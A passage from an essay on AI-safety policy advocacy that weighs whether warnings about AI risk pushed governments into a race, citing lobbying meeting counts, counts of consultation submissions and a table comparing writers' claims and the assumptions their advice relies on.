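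If he is right about Europe, an alarming model led at least some governments towards something close to AI advantage. He concluded instead that officials had still not heard the argument often enough. According to figures he cited from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, the European Commission held 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. He wanted advocacy groups to employ as many people as research groups, or even three times as many. He acknowledged that he runs an advocacy organisation himself.

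He also accused his own side of hiding its views. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for firm limits on AI, had drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk in it. CeSIA refused to sign it. Separately, he found that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation mentioned existential risk. A reader who repeated the analysis with an AI model found that 7% raised loss of control or something similar. Both figures are low enough to make it harder to believe that governments in 2026 were hearing about extinction from every side, although they don't cover private briefings.

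The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which came from outside the movement, warned that once governments were alarmed, export controls and limited releases could concentrate control in a few companies and American agencies. Efforts to keep models from bad actors might also divert money from repairing vulnerable computer systems. The concern about concentrated power applies even if no government is racing, because a state can gain a great deal of power over AI while sincerely trying to make it safer.

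### From what happened to what to do

Most of these writers pair a claim about the past with advice that usually depends on a further assumption. The table gives each writer's best evidence and the assumption that would still have to hold.

| Writer | Claim about the past | Best evidence offered | What the advice also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau-Taylor | Warnings helped create the leading AI companies | Named investors, events and grants | Officials react as entrepreneurs did, and better institutions would handle AI more safely |
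| Leicht | Early briefings worked because politicians knew little | Sunak's case | Advocates can drop some demands without losing the ones that matter |
| Director of the Center for AI Policy | Too few people lobbied | An estimate of staff numbers | More lobbying for rules does not also increase the wish to race |
| Futerman | Slight awareness produced a useful British institute | The institute itself | Advocates can tell how aware a government is |
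| Marcus | Talk of imminent AGI made officials covet AI | None about the officials' motives | Officials would have been calmer if advocates had made more modest claims |
| Head of CeSIA | Officials have rarely heard the full argument | His meetings and counts of submissions | Officials who hear it more often will choose restraint |

Whittlestone is not in the table because her advice hardly depends on who was to blame. It only requires some policies to serve both safety and a government's other aims, and the British institute's cyber tests suggest that some do.

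Whether past warnings pushed governments into a race does not settle whether advocates should keep warning them. If the warnings did, silence now would leave officials still believing that AI is powerful, with fewer people to tell them that it is dangerous. An advocate who believes the warnings of 2023 did no harm can still decide against alarming a minister whose first question would probably be how to get the technology before China does.
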